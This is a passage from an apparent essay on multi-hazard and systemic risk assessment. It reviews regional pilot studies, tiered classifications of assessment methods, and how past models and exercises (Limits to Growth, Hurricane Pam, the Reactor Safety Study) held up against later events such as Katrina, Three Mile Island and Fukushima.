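The framework lets analysts study each hazard separately if the hazards and the parts of the system do not depend on each other. Analysts add complexity only where they find a dependency. This is a good rule for AI too, since it keeps analysts from treating every possible link as important.

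Teams in two regions quantified at least part of the problem. The Scandinavian team assessed indirect risk with a general equilibrium model, which simulates how prices and production adjust across an economy. The Danube team used an agent-based model, which simulates many separate decision-makers (these "agents" are not AI systems), and discussed preliminary results with local experts. Much of the other work was qualitative. Teams drew system boundaries and mapped connections through discussion, and worked with stakeholders to judge which risks mattered most.

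The first step was among the hardest. The Canary Islands team called it "highly ambiguous", and the Danube team had to decide what to leave out of a region covering 14 countries. Each team drew its boundaries differently, so the five results are hard to compare. Data were a problem even in Scandinavia, where researchers sometimes didn't know what data they needed for indirect risks. Some physical scientists had little experience of running interviews and workshops. The project designed its six-step framework before finishing its software and other tools, which did not fit neatly into the steps.

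The teams still valued the framework, mainly because it broke a confusing problem into stages and gave scientists and officials a common reference point. In Scandinavia, it helped the team see that water-related risks were central and decide whether to involve national or local officials. However, the evidence for these benefits comes from project documents, a survey and a focus group with the teams themselves. No matching region carried out a conventional study of one hazard at a time, so the project can't show how much better the combined approach was.

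### The gap between theory and practice

Tiggeloven and colleagues found similar obstacles on a larger scale when they examined a UN review of progress under the Sendai Framework, the international agreement on disaster risk for 2015 to 2030. They group the problems into missing knowledge and data, fragmented government, and a lack of money and skills. These problems reinforce one another. If a flood agency and a power regulator work separately, neither has much reason to pay for a study of how floods affect power. Without that study, they have little evidence that they should work together.

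Their account draws on a 2024 conference that MYRIAD-EU helped organise and a survey of 86 participants, two-thirds of whom were early-career researchers. It is therefore better evidence of what frustrates researchers than of what disaster managers need.

*Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* (Logan, Rachunok and colleagues, 2026) sorts risk assessment methods into three tiers by what they can represent. Suppose a tsunami damages a bridge. A Tier 1 method estimates the cost of the bridge. A Tier 2 method also counts the patients who can't reach hospital because the road is closed. A Tier 3 method can also include feedback loops. For example, if the bridge carried the power line to the depots that store repair equipment, losing the bridge would delay its own repair.

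Logan and colleagues say that assessments used in practice rarely go beyond Tier 1 or a basic form of Tier 2. On their scale, an impact chain belongs in Tier 2 because it has no loops, while the stock-and-flow model of recovery capacity belongs in Tier 3. Undheim's model covers the end of civilisation, but it is hard to place even in Tier 2 because he did not trace how one event would lead to the next.

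### Tests against later events

Logan and colleagues argue that analysts of complex systems often can't validate a model in the usual way. History is only one of many ways events could have gone, so a model that reproduces it exactly may have been fitted to chance events. They recommend aiming for "defensibility" instead, which means stating assumptions openly, drawing on different viewpoints, and revising the model as conditions change.

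An open model is easier to criticise, but it can still be wrong. The consultations that Pittore and colleagues recommend for impact chains have the same limit. Models are worth testing against later events where possible. Compound-event statistics are easier to test than most combined assessments because weather records contain many droughts and floods.

The global model in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) has had half a century of such testing. It linked population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources, and its standard run ended in collapse during the twenty-first century. In 2008, Graham Turner of CSIRO found that 30 years of data matched the standard run fairly well. In 2021, Gaya Herrington found that the data most closely matched two other runs, one ending in collapse and the other in a much milder slowdown. The runs differ little before about 2020, so the good match mostly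 shows that the model got the years of growth right and is very weak evidence about the collapse.

In July 2004, American officials rehearsed their response to Hurricane Pam, an invented storm that flooded New Orleans, trapped residents and overwhelmed hospitals. Hurricane Katrina tested the scenario 13 months later, when it flooded the city. The exercise was right about the flood and much of the disruption, but its estimate of more than 60,000 deaths was over 30 times too high, partly because far more people left in time than the planners had assumed. The scenario also had water flowing over the levees, but during Katrina many of them broke.

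The strongest example comes from nuclear power. American regulators had focused on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. In 1975, the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen, used fault trees and related methods to examine combinations of failures, and found that small leaks, equipment faults and human mistakes together contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks did. Such a combination occurred in March 1979 at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

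The study had identified the right kind of accident, but its numbers were less reliable. A 1978 review concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty, and the US nuclear regulator stopped relying on the study's overall risk estimate two months before the accident. Like the hurricane exercise, the study was more useful for identifying how things could go wrong than for estimating how often they would or how severe the results would be.

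### Whether combined assessments changed decisions

The American nuclear regulator also changed its rules after risk studies examined combined failures. Safety systems already had to keep working if any single component failed, but a plant could meet this standard with two diesel generators and still have no protection against losing both while the outside power was off. The studies showed that this combination contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown. In 1988, the regulator required every plant to be able to withstand a total loss of alternating-current power for a set time.

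The US station blackout rule was an improvement because it required nuclear plants to cope for a set time without AC power from the grid or emergency generators, but that time was typically four or eight hours. At Fukushima, where the earthquake and tsunami had also damaged much of the equipment needed for repairs, some reactors had no AC power for more than a week. Analysts can identify the right combination of failures and still underestimate how long the failures will last.

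Two examples from Logan and colleagues show how a narrower analysis can lead to a poor choice. When heavy rain damages a rural bridge, repairs may cost little even though whole communities lose access to shops and emergency services. A council that ranked bridges by repair cost would give this one too little protection. Similarly, an engineer who modelled only the water would miss that higher levees can attract new building to the land behind them, so that a later flood does more damage.

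Sometimes a single-hazard study would have been enough, as a better tsunami study might have been for Fukushima's generators. In other cases, officials had a combined assessment but did not act on it. After Katrina, a congressional inquiry found that officials had not fully carried out the lessons of the Hurricane Pam exercise. The exercise had already given them a frightening and largely accurate scenario, so a more sophisticated model might not have helped much.

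The invented country could test a combined assessment on small events before relying on it for large ones. Suppose the payments company considers only its own equipment and expects one in ten long power cuts to stop payments. A second group also considers the loss of phone lines and repair crews, and its combined assessment predicts six in ten. Both groups write down their forecasts in advance. If payments then stop in five of the next ten long power cuts, the combined assessment has done much better. If the company's figure were right, five or more stoppages in ten cuts would occur only about once in 600 tries. The government would have good reason to pay for larger batteries, but it would still know very little about the chance of a permanent collapse.
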